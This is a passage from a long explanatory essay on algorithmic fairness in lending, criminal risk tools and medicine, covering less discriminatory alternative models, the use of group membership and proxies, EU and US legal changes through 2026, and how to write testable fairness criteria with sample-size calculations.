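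Laufer and colleagues first asked whether an alternative with equal selection rates can exist. A rule's usefulness here is the share of good borrowers it approves minus the share of defaulters it approves, across both groups. The lender's existing rule scores 0.6. A rule that approved all 900 good borrowers, plus 300 defaulters in group B, would have equal selection rates and score 0.73. Laufer and colleagues prove that some rule with equal selection rates always does at least as well as the existing one unless the existing one scores above a limit, which is 0.73 in this example. Few real models are that good, so a lender can't defend itself by saying that differing base rates make its gap inevitable. But a lender could use the equal-rate rule only if it knew who would repay.

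Finding the best alternative is also hard for a computer. The problem is what computer scientists call NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Laufer and colleagues show that this is a weak excuse, because a lender that knew the relevant probabilities could efficiently get as close to the best as it liked. A real lender has only a sample of data, so it has to search by trial and error:

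1. Train up to 100 versions of a model, each on a different random sample of the training data.
2. Measure the gap in selection rates for each version on a second set of data.
3. Choose the version with the smallest gap.
4. Check its gap and its usefulness on a third set that played no part in the choice.

On Adult, this procedure reduced the gap by about one percentage point for random forests, and usefulness rose slightly. For decision trees, the gap fell by 4.5 points with no clear loss of usefulness. For logistic regression, equality rose by 1.7 points and usefulness fell by 1.9. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the procedure produced no reliable improvement. Retraining at random takes little compute, so a lender has little reason not to try it, but it won't close a gap of 18 points.

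The search can also mislead. Among the random forests trained on the Adult dataset, the version chosen in step 3 had the smallest gap in step 4 only 37% of the time. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for this.

Plaintiffs can make the opposite mistake. A lawyer with the lender's old records and a list of its new applicants could propose a rule that approves every new applicant and, among past borrowers, only those who repaid. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, but it would be useless. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts can't rely on measured performance alone and must ask whether the alternative could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants.

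*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test for part of this problem. The test allows for limited data and for outcomes the lender never sees. It assumes that there is no better alternative to the lender's model, then checks for evidence against that assumption. The standard is strict because an alternative must be at least as accurate for each group. With little data, the test may fail to detect a better alternative, so finding no evidence of one doesn't prove that the lender's model is the fairest available.

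### Can we escape by changing the decision?

People searching for better models treat the loan and the applicants as fixed. Green thinks this is why the conflict looks inescapable, and that reformers can escape it by narrowing the difference in base rates or by reducing the harm to people who are turned down.

The first route works, and the lender may not have to wait for society to change, because base rates depend partly on what the lender offers. Suppose smaller loans and payment holidays raise group B's repayment rate from 30% to 45%, and the lender still approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of defaulters. It would approve 47% of group B instead of 38%, and 77% of those approved would repay instead of 63%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.68 to 0.84. Halving the difference in base rates would also halve Smola and Smola's minimum, from 18 points to nine.

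The second route reduces the harm the gaps cause without narrowing them. If people whom the lender refused could get a similar loan from a credit union, the gaps in the lender's table would be just as wide but would do less damage. Green mostly makes the careful claim that such reforms would lower the stakes of the dilemma. Calling this an "escape" from the impossibility theorem overstates it, because the measures would still conflict. The conflict may also return in a new form. A court that offers high-risk defendants support instead of jail no longer harms defendants it wrongly rates high-risk, but if it has only 100 places, it must still decide which group's needy members to miss.

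Still, an unequal ratio seems a poor reason to reject a good reform. In a 2018 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Green and Hu argued that calling a clash of statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The theorems also take the target as given, so they don't rule out gains from changing it. Changing the target made the hospitals' tool both fairer and more accurate about illness.

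### Scarce data and scarce places

Many apparent trade-offs come from a shortage that somebody could fix, such as missing information. With 520 loans, the lender had to let its repayment rate fall from 90% to 80% to give good borrowers in both groups the same chance of a loan. Suppose it buys records that show exactly which of the 340 people in group B who score 60% would repay. It can then equalise those chances with a repayment rate of 92%, compared with 94% if it ignored fairness. Fairness now lowers the repayment rate by less than two points instead of 10, although the base rates have not changed.

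Real records are never perfect, but improving them can reduce the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), which concerns property tax assessments, cites earlier work in which researchers made models both fairer and more accurate by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had. If a developer reports a trade-off after using only the data already available, it may result from a limited data budget.

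Better predictions, however, don't increase the number of loans available. With 520 loans, any increase for group B means fewer for group A. With money for 820, the lender could keep all 520 and add the 300 from the earlier lottery. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who bears the cost of the lottery's 120 defaults. Shareholders, taxpayers and borrowers will have different views, so the size of the budget is a political question even when the developer is given a fixed number.

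Neither remedy makes the base rates equal. Even if the lender buys every useful record and finds more money, it can't have exactly equal error rates and equally reliable approvals in both groups unless its predictions are perfect. That part of the conflict is mathematical, so the manager will have to choose which inequality to accept and explain the choice to the people it affects.

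## Should a system take group membership into account?

A lender could give group B a lower threshold so that good borrowers in that group have a better chance of a loan. It would then have to look at each applicant's group before deciding. Many people think a lender should never do that, and US law mostly forbids it.

The main argument for ignoring group membership is that people should be judged as individuals. Nobody chooses to be born into group B, and a lender that counts membership for or against an applicant judges that person partly by what others did. President Trump's executive order of April 2025, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, promises that people will be treated "as individuals, not components of a particular race or group". A flat ban is also more practical, because it is easier to follow and to check. A rule that permits helpful uses of race depends on officials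 to tell them from harmful ones, and officials have a poor record at this.

Supporters of awareness reply that deleting the group column from the data doesn't make the decision blind to group membership, because proxies remain. Deleting it also stops the lender from finding out whether it is harming anyone, since nobody could have calculated its error rates for groups A and B without a record of who belonged to which. Some differences between groups also matter to the decision, an assumption built into tests of difference awareness in language models.

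Much of this argument depends on how the lender uses the information. Supporters of blindness mainly object to using the trait as an input, which means letting it affect a new applicant's score or threshold.

The lender could instead use the trait only in training, as in the reweighting method, and score new applicants without it. Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley describe a drawback of this approach in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018). In their invented hiring data, women have less work experience and longer hair than men. A model trained to narrow the hiring gap, but not given applicants' sex as an input, gives higher scores for long hair. This helps long-haired men and hurts short-haired women. An openly lower threshold for women would do neither.

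Finally, the lender could keep the trait in a separate file and use it only for testing. No individual decision then depends on the trait, so the objection from individuality is much weaker. The remaining concerns are privacy and the possibility that managers who see a gap may feel pressure to close it by any means. US lenders generally may not ask people who want a personal loan about their race, so those who test for racial gaps often estimate race from proxies such as surnames and addresses.

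### When is a correlated trait a proxy?

In the redlining example, 80% of the people in the south of the city belong to group B, so the odds that an applicant who lives there belongs to group B are 4 to 1. If the applicant's choice of supermarket is just as strong a clue, and is unrelated to address within each group, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. A third such clue raises them to 64 to 1, or over 98%. A model with hundreds of variables can therefore infer group membership even if it isn't one of those variables.

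Banning every variable that carries some information about group membership would leave the lender with almost no variables to use, since even income differs between the groups. Somebody therefore has to decide which correlated traits to treat like the protected attribute itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four accounts, which give different answers about the redlining lender's use of addresses.

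| Account | A trait is a proxy if ... | Is address a proxy here? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical fit | it overlaps closely with the group | Perhaps, since 80% of group B lives in the south |
| Information value | it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the group | No, since northerners repay more often within each group too |
| Explanation | past injustice explains why it picks out the people it does | Yes, if discrimination kept group B out of the north |
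| Intention | the decision maker uses it to select for or against the group | Only if the lender chose it for that purpose |

Statistical correlation alone doesn't settle how closely a trait must overlap with a group to count as a proxy for it, or in which direction. Nearly all graduates of women's colleges are women, but most women did not go to one. In 1979, the US Supreme Court considered a similar question about a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for civil service jobs. Almost all veterans were men, but the court did not treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, partly because many men were not veterans. It also found no evidence that legislators had adopted the preference to exclude women.

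The information-value account has a clear rationale. If society forbids employers to use sex, it should also forbid them to use a trait that is useful only because it reveals sex. But this account allows the use of postcodes, because they also reflect wealth. Deborah Hellman's explanatory account rules out postcodes but also much else, perhaps including the use of savings, which group B lacks because lenders refused its parents mortgages. The intention account doesn't cover people who cause the same harm through carelessness.

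Information value is probably the most usable of the four for a developer deciding what to remove, because the developer can test whether a variable still predicts repayment within each group. This test requires data on group membership.

### Taking race out of a kidney equation

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. The estimate is around 100 or more in a healthy young adult and falls as kidney disease progresses. From 2009, a standard equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for black patients, because black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine than other people with the same measured kidney function.

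For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7 milligrams per decilitre, the equation estimated kidney function at 18 if he was white and 21 if he was black. US patients who are not on dialysis start to build up time on the transplant waiting list at 20 or below, so he could start only if he was white.

In 2021, a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a new equation that leaves out race and gives an estimate of 19 for both men. Lesley Inker and colleagues developed it in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021) and compared estimates with direct measurements of kidney function. The table gives the median error.

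| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the race term without refitting the equation would have made the estimates worse for black patients. The refitted equation is no more accurate than the old one, since its errors for black patients are about as large but in the opposite direction, and its errors for everyone else are larger. The case for using it depends on the consequences of those errors, because an estimate that is too high can delay a diagnosis or a transplant.

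James Diao and colleagues calculated in *Clinical Implications of Removing Race From Estimates of Kidney Function* (2021) that removing race from the equation could raise the share of black adults diagnosed with chronic kidney disease from 14.9% to 18.4%. Some of those newly diagnosed would get treatment earlier, but others might lose the chance to donate a kidney or take certain drugs. Inker and colleagues found that equations with a second blood marker, cystatin C, were more accurate and showed smaller differences between the groups.

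The US transplant network also told hospitals to find black candidates whom the old equation had held back and to credit them with the lost waiting time. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 people had gained an average of two years, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which was running the list. Kidneys are scarce, so other candidates moved down. The remedy also took race into account, since hospitals needed to know which patients were black.

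Including race in a medical algorithm can help black patients as well as harm them. In *Race Adjustments in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities in Data Quality*, Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson (2024) studied predictions of colorectal cancer. Family history predicted cancer less well for black participants, possibly because their records of it were less reliable. A model without race underestimated their risk, and adding race put more of them in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

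### Leaving sex out of a risk tool

Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores sex tends to overstate their risk. Suppose 800 men and 200 women have the same record, and 60% of the men and 45% of the women would reoffend. A tool that ignores sex would score everyone at 57%. A court that detains people who score above 50% would then detain all 200 women, although their 45% risk is below the threshold.

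Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. The women reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a version of COMPAS that takes sex into account, on the grounds that doing so makes the scores more accurate.

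The same argument does not apply to adding race to COMPAS. By ProPublica's counts, black defendants rated higher-risk were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants rated higher-risk, so adding race would be unlikely to lower black defendants' scores.

A man with the same record as a woman can still object that he gets a higher score because of what other men did. Courts have sometimes accepted this objection even when the statistics were sound. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21 by showing that police had arrested 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drunk driving. The US Supreme Court struck the law down because the arrest of 2% of young men was a poor reason to restrict all of them. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice stopped insurers from charging men and women different premiums. Sex can be a good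 predictor of accidents, but the court gave equal treatment more weight.

### The EU permits sensitive data for finding and correcting bias

European data protection law forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, as *EU digital laws* explains. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A European lender can therefore compare men with women under the ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to compare ethnic groups.

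The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) provides a broader exception than before. It amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which places extra duties on "high-risk" systems such as those that assess people for credit or jobs. Under the new Article 4a, providers of high-risk systems may process special categories of data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They have to meet six conditions:

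- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people can see the data, under strict controls and with a record of access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
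- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The earlier exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to organisations that deploy those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. The same conditions apply, and the bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The stated reason is that deployers can also cause bias, and that tools outside the high-risk list, such as some that assess permit applications, can exclude groups from public services. Article 4a allows these additional organisations to test for bias but doesn't require them to.

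In January 2026, the EU's two data protection bodies asked lawmakers to limit such processing to what is strictly necessary and define it narrowly, according to the National Law Review. Their caution is reasonable, since a file that lists people's ethnicity or religion is dangerous if it leaks. But the ban on access by other parties may make it hard for an outside auditor to repeat a provider's tests.

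The conditions suit testing well and training fairly well. They would be hard to meet if the system used ethnicity as an input, because the lender would need to keep the data for as long as it made decisions.

### The US retreat from disparate impact

US law distinguishes disparate impact from disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. A lower threshold for group B would be disparate treatment even if the lender meant well. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into statute and, in the same act, banned different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

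Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants and were not significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that the law also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

An employer that tries to avoid liability for disparate impact can become liable for disparate treatment. New Haven's fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better and it feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the department lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for disparate impact.

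The Trump administration has come down on the side of blindness. The April 2025 order aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", in the words that Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* quotes. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, it told agencies to give such cases low priority and asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state versions of the doctrine. Several changes followed:

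- In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The health department did the same in July 2026, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its lending rules from 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* adds that the bureau also restricted special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders can serve disadvantaged groups.
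- On 8 December 2026, the EEOC voted to end a 60-year-old requirement for tens of thousands of companies to report the make-up of their workforces, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026).

The last of these affects testing. Seyfarth recounts that when the EEOC proposed the change in July, Commissioner Kotagal defended the data as a way to detect disparate impact, and Chair Lucas cited the Justice Department's legal opinion in response. Employers can still keep their own records, but the government will have less information about where to look for disparate impact.

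That opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), explains the administration's reasons most fully. It argues that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer liable for effects alone has a motive to balance its workforce by race. The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to expose probable intentional discrimination. It adds that even a neutral policy is intentional discrimination if the employer adopts it to change the racial balance.

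On that reasoning, an employer choosing between two equally accurate hiring models may be at legal risk if it picks one because it has the higher impact ratio. But if the employer refuses the less discriminatory model, it could lose a disparate-impact case.

Critics reject the premise. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* argues that the order rests on a misunderstanding of the law, and a former EEOC administrative judge told HR Dive that the order violated federal law. The court in *Griggs* reasoned that a needless barrier does the same damage whether or not anyone intended it. This reasoning matters more for software, because a scoring model has no intentions and a refused applicant would struggle to prove that somebody chose its inputs to exclude a group.

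Disparate-impact doctrine still applies outside the federal agencies because the DOJ's June opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* notes that New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rules in 2025 and Massachusetts reached a settlement with a student lender partly over AI models that could harm black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

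Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by requiring companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). As of late November, the new law was still due to start on 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (May 2026).

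Under Colorado's new AI law, a company that refuses someone a loan or a job with the help of an automated system has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. If someone wins a discrimination case under existing state law, the developer and deployer share liability according to fault.

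Businesses still find this burdensome. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". For group fairness, the larger problem is that a refused applicant can spot a wrong income figure in an explanation but can't tell from it that group B gets two-thirds as many loans.

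### Who gains, and do they accept it?

A developer can build two versions of a system, one that uses group membership and one that ignores it, and compare the results for each group. In *Fairness without Harm*, Berk Ustun, Yang Liu and David Parkes (2019) propose that each group should do at least as well under the version that uses group membership as under the one that ignores it, and that no group should do better under the rule meant for another group.

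The answer can depend on the threshold for detention. At 50%, a risk tool that uses sex releases 200 women whom the blind tool would detain, and still detains the men, whose score rises from 57% to 60%. At 58%, the blind tool would release everybody, while the tool that uses sex would detain all 800 men without helping any women. As the kidney equation showed, the comparison also has to cover how errors affect people, not only how large the errors are.

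People may reasonably object to a system using their group membership even when it helps them. Some black patients might prefer a slightly worse estimate to one that treats race as a fact about their kidneys. Hailey Joren and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Participatory Personalization in Classification* that people should decide whether to disclose a trait after learning how much it would improve their predictions. That suits a clinic, where patients mostly want the estimate to be right, but it works less well in court. Women would disclose their sex to get a lower risk score, and the judge could infer that anyone who didn't was a man, so men would be worse off without having had a real choice.

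## How a commitment becomes a test that a system can fail

Whatever a lender decides about using group membership, it will probably promise to treat both groups fairly. No result could contradict that promise as it stands, because the lender can always choose the measure that makes it look fair. To make the promise testable, the lender has to write down in advance which result would count as breaking it.

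### Seven things to write down

1. Name the harm and who bears it. The lender's mistakes harm good borrowers whom it refuses, and also people who take a loan, default and ruin their credit record. One measure is unlikely to protect both.
2. Check that the target measures what matters. The lender counts a loan as a success if the customer repays within two years. Staff could phone 100 customers who repaid and ask how they managed it. If many skipped rent or borrowed elsewhere, the target counts hardship as success, and no test that relies on it will reveal the problem.
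3. Choose a measure and justify it. For wrongful refusals, an obvious choice is the share of good borrowers who get loans. The justification should admit what this leaves out, such as any injustice behind the difference in base rates.
4. Fix the tolerance before testing. Group B has 300 good borrowers in every 1,000 applicants, so if their approval rate is 10 points lower than group A's, 30 more of them go without a loan. Managers can discuss whether 30 is too many while they don't know the result. Afterwards, they will be tempted to pick a figure that their system meets.
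5. Choose the subgroups. If half of group B's good borrowers are women, the lender could approve 95% of the men and 65% of the women and still report 80% for the group. But every extra comparison needs enough people, so it makes sense to begin where there is some reason to expect harm.
6. Set the sample size, counting only the people whom the measure covers. A test on 1,000 applicants from group B includes only 300 good borrowers.
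7. State what happens on failure. For example, a named manager might have to stop automatic refusals within a week and send those cases to loan officers until the system passes a test on new data.

### Three finished criteria

For the lender with a 50% threshold, this procedure might produce the following criteria.

| | Accuracy | Fairness | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Wrong decisions of either kind | Good borrowers in one group get fewer loans | Loans leave poor borrowers in trouble |
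| Measure | Share of decisions that are correct in each group | Share of good borrowers approved in group A, minus the share in group B | Share of people behind on rent or bills after two years, with a loan and without |
| People tested | 1,000 applicants per group | The good borrowers among them | 800 applicants who score 60% and have little savings; a lottery gives half of them a loan |
| Pass mark | The 95% confidence interval is above 75% in both groups | The interval lies between −10 and +10 points | The whole interval favours people with a loan |
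| On failure | Loan officers decide while developers retrain the model | Automatic refusals stop | The lender tries smaller loans or payment holidays and tests again |

The lender passes on accuracy because it is right 80% of the time in both groups, with an interval of 77.5% to 82.5%. The pass mark is above 70% because the lender could reach 70% in group B by refusing everyone.

The system also passes on fairness. It approves 80% of good borrowers in both groups, and with 600 good borrowers in group A and 300 in group B, the interval for the gap runs from −5.5 to +5.5 points. With a tolerance of five points, the system would fail even though the observed gap is zero, and it would have to be tested on about 1,230 applicants per group to pass. Raising its threshold to 80% would widen the gap to 60 points, and it would fail at any sensible tolerance.

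These results assume that the lender knows who would have repaid among the people it refused. A real lender could find out by lending to a random sample of them, but this is slow and expensive. If it made 100 such loans in group B, only about 10 people would repay, too few to tell whether the lender normally approves 70% of the group's good borrowers or 90%.

The equity test is harder still. Suppose 20% of the people with loans are behind on rent or bills after two years, and 30% of those without. The interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 16 points in favour of the loans, so the lender passes. If the figures were 26% and 30%, it would fail, because the interval would include zero. Only 420 of every 2,000 applicants score 60%, so finding 800 who also have little savings would take at least 3,800 applicants. The lottery also turns away 400 people, 240 of whom would have repaid. Turning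 them away is easier to defend if the lender can't afford to lend to everyone who scores 60%, since it would have to refuse some of them anyway.

### When scarce data looks like fairness

A standard significance test asks whether a gap is too large to put down to chance. For two approval rates, it divides the gap by the amount of random variation we would expect if the groups really had the same rate:

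*z* = (*a* − *b*) ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n* + 1/*m*))

*a* and *b* are the two groups' approval rates, *p* is the approval rate for both groups combined, and *n* and *m* are the groups' sizes. By convention, the gap is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The table applies this test to the lender's approval rates of 56% and 38%.

| People per group | *z* | Significant? | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
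|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.80 | No | −1 to 37 points |
| 100 | 2.55 | Yes | 4 to 32 points |
| 1,000 | 8.06 | Yes | 14 to 22 points |

The gap is 18 points in every row, but a lender that tests 50 people per group can report that it found no significant difference. Its data are consistent with anything from no gap to a gap of 37 points. If "not significant" counts as a pass, the lender has a reason to collect as little data as possible.

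The same test is too strict when data are plentiful. With about 19,200 people per group, the difference between approval rates of 50% and 51% is statistically significant, though hardly anyone would care about a gap of one percentage point.

Reversing the burden of proof deals with both problems. The lender then has to show that the gap is smaller than its tolerance, and if the data can't show this, it fails. (Regulators use similar logic for generic medicines, whose makers have to show that the body absorbs them about as well as the original.) Suppose the tolerance is 10 points, approval rates are near 50% and the test finds no gap. The confidence interval has to fit within 10 points on either side of zero, so

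1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 ÷ *n*) ≤ 0.10

This gives about 193 people per group. Halving the tolerance to five points would roughly quadruple that number, to 769.

In practice, 193 people per group is too few. Even if the lender treats the groups identically, their approval rates in a sample will usually differ by a few points, which is enough to fail the test at this sample size. To have an 80% chance of passing when there is no true gap, the lender needs about 526 people per group.

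The reversal is hard on small lenders and small groups. A lender that sees 60 applicants a year from a minority group can't pass this test for years, however fair it is. It could combine several years of data, which is slow, or accept a wider tolerance for that group, which gives the smallest groups the least protection. It may be better to treat "not enough data" as a separate result with its own consequence, such as having a loan officer review every refusal until more data come in.

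### The European rules

European law will soon require some testing of this kind. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Their data must be sufficiently representative, and they must state their assumptions about what the data measure. The lender would have to state its assumption that repayment within two years is a good sign of a successful loan.

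Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". Providers must declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the system's instructions. Both articles apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems such as the lender's, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Neither article specifies how accurate a system must be or how large a gap is too large. Lawmakers left such details to technical standards, which the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU has published it in its Official Journal, the law presumes that conforming systems meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason lawmakers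 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. By October 2026, the EU had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft, and went out for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes what it would require of providers:

- They identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
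- They choose a measure for each risk and justify it.
- They fix their tolerances before testing.
- They record all of this in a bias profile, a term the IEEE's standard on bias also uses, which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

The draft acknowledges that a system can't do best on every measure at once. It also reverses the burden of proof, so a provider has to show that its system is acceptable. The Charter's list of protected attributes is broader than most, since it includes property and social origin as well as race and sex. A lender that started from that list would have to consider whether poor applicants are at risk, whichever group they belong to.

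Testing is mandatory for the data and for the system's output, but only recommended for real-world outcomes. Testing against the lender's accuracy and fairness criteria would therefore probably be mandatory, while testing against its equity criterion would be recommended. A provider could comply without finding out whether loans made with its system leave people in debt.

The draft's definition of bias also gives providers some discretion. DIN, Germany's standards body, summarises the draft's scope in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where bias includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A provider that wanted its system to favour people with rich parents might argue that the resulting gap isn't unwanted. It would still have to justify its choice of measure and show that its system doesn't discriminate illegally.

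### The American framework

The closest US counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It lists fairness, "with their harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI systems, and divides an organisation's work into four functions. Govern covers assigning responsibility and deciding how much risk to accept, and map covers establishing what a system is for and whom it may affect. Measure and manage cover testing and deciding what to do about the results.

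The NIST framework is voluntary. The *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), from the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts and reviewed in October 2026, notes that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule. An American lender could follow it closely and still have no pass mark that anyone else would recognise. A European lender will also set its own pass mark under the draft standard, but it will have to do so before testing and show the mark to the authorities.

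Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that NIST, in its framework, asks organisations to consult relevant outsiders and decide whether an AI system is appropriate at all. That decision comes before the lender's three criteria, which are all based on the assumption that the lender will use a scoring system.

The framework is also under revision. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove some of the framework's language, including references to diversity, equity and inclusion. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), an industry guide from March, reports that the framework keeps its four functions and still includes Measure 2.11, on evaluating fairness and bias. The lender could run the same tests if the word "equity" were removed, but it might feel less pressure to run the third one.

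### Eighteen people write their own tests

In both Europe and America, people affected by an AI system have little say in what counts as passing a test. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, examined what such people would choose. They recruited 18 people with no training in AI and showed them a model that used German loan records to rate applicants' credit as good or bad, with 76% accuracy.

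In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants first explained in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then showed them eight standard measures as examples and helped them turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. Each participant also set a tolerance and saw how the model performed. Together, the participants wrote 47 criteria.

| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
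|---|---|---|
| Procedural: how the model uses its inputs | 18 | Credit history must count for more than any other input |
| One standard measure | 15 | Good borrowers in unskilled jobs have the same chance of a good rating as those in other jobs |
| Several standard measures combined | 8 | Changing an applicant's sex never changes the rating, and men and women get good ratings at equal rates |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | Among bad borrowers with short loans, foreign and other workers have the same chance of a good rating |

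The largest category has little to do with error rates, the main subject of the technical literature. Ten of the 18 procedural criteria banned certain inputs outright. One participant wanted the model to ignore sex, foreign-worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone. An auditor can easily test such criteria by reading the list of inputs, without recruiting borrowers. But they offer weak protection, because proxies for the banned inputs remain. The criterion about credit history is harder to check in a complex model than in the simple one used here, where each input has a single weight.

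Of the 15 criteria that used one standard measure, only two compared people by age or sex. The other 13 used other traits, such as having an unskilled job. A provider working from a legal list of protected groups might never think to compare unskilled workers with everyone else.

Most of the tolerances were between 0% and 20%. The invented lender's 18-point gap in approval rates would pass a test of equal selection rates with a tolerance of 20 points, but fail with a tolerance of 10. Two participants rejected a single cutoff and set different tolerances for different situations. Participants also disagreed about how many criteria a system has to meet. Eight wanted it to meet a certain number, and two of those eight wanted it to meet all of them. A lender that had to meet only two of its three criteria could skip the expensive test of equity.

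The study shows that people without technical training can write criteria precise enough to test, at least with an expert beside them. The 18 participants had an average age of 31 and were recruited through a university, so they aren't a cross-section of borrowers and their criteria don't establish what the public wants. The eight examples may also have influenced what they wrote, although the researchers told them the examples weren't meant to change their views.

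A lender couldn't adopt all 47 criteria, because some of them will conflict. It would do better to use sessions like these at the first step to find harms its own staff had missed. European law sets a weaker standard. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the AI Act encourages certain deployers to involve affected groups only "where appropriate" when they assess a system's effects on fundamental rights.

### Should providers set their own tests?

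Napolitano's main complaint about the European rules is that providers will choose what "fair" means and then, in most cases, check their own work. Most high-risk systems used in employment, credit, education and welfare don't need an outside audit before use. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, so a rejected applicant can't find out which measure the provider chose or how large a gap it considered acceptable.

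Discrimination then comes to light only if someone looks for it. Napolitano gives the example of Facebook's job adverts. The campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook showed adverts for preschool teachers in France to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the adverts did not target either sex. Regulators in the Netherlands and France concluded in 2025 that this was discriminatory. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that its algorithms are meant to reach the people most interested in each advert. The system may have been working well by that measure, so it matters who chooses the measure.

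Critics also distrust the bodies that write the standards. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that the AI Act assigns difficult moral questions to organisations whose expertise is mainly technical. A committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to settle such questions by itself, but it may never finish if it waits for everybody to agree.

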